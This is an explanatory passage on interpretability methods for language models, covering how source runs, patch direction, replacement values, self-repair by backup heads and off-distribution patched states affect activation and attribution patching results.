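Most of these comparisons treat the patched or edited run as the right answer. That run accurately measures the effect of one change, but a component's importance can depend on which change the experimenter makes.

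The source run determines which components can show an effect. When "yet" replaces "so", any component that has the same activation in both runs gets a score of zero. A head that registers the instruction to choose between "able" and "unable" may be essential, but its activation is the same for both sentences. Finding it would require a source text with a different instruction.

The accuracy of attribution patching also varies with the source of the replacement values, and the effect differs between models. In Zhang and Wang's tests on the name task, the median error on GPT-2 was 5 per cent with activations from another prompt and 13 per cent with zeros. On Pythia-410M, zeros gave the lower error, at 9 per cent compared with 13 per cent for activations from another prompt.

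Another choice is the direction of the patch. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues put activations from the altered prompt into the original run, while Wulff and Cangelosi put original activations into the altered run. These can give opposite results when either of two components is enough, as in the three-input network:

| Patch | Change from x1 alone | Change from x2 alone | Change from both |
|---|---|---|---|
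| Values from (0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Values from (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows that neither input is necessary, and the second shows that either is sufficient. Attribution patching gives the correct single effects in both directions here, but comparing an estimate from one direction with a measurement from the other would show a large error.

Components can also compensate for one another. Suppose one head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and a backup head adds 1.5 only when the first head's contribution is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the logit by 0.5. That is the correct effect of removal, but it understates the 2 that the head adds when the model runs normally. Wulff and Cangelosi mention such self-repair as a possible reason for the negative effects they found in some late layers, though they did not test it.

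A patched network may also be in a state that no text produces. After a patch, one layer can contain the activation for "yet" while the other tokens and layers still carry the activations for "so". Each activation occurs naturally, but the combination may not, and the later layers were not trained on it. Ablating a feature to zero or steering it far beyond its usual range can cause the same problem, as can replacing part of an image with something unfamiliar to the network.

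Smaller changes reduce this risk. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the weakest steering strength that had a measurable effect on a separate probe. But as the change shrinks, the measured effect divided by the size of the change approaches the gradient, so the intervention increasingly tests local sensitivity and gives less evidence about what would happen if the feature were absent.
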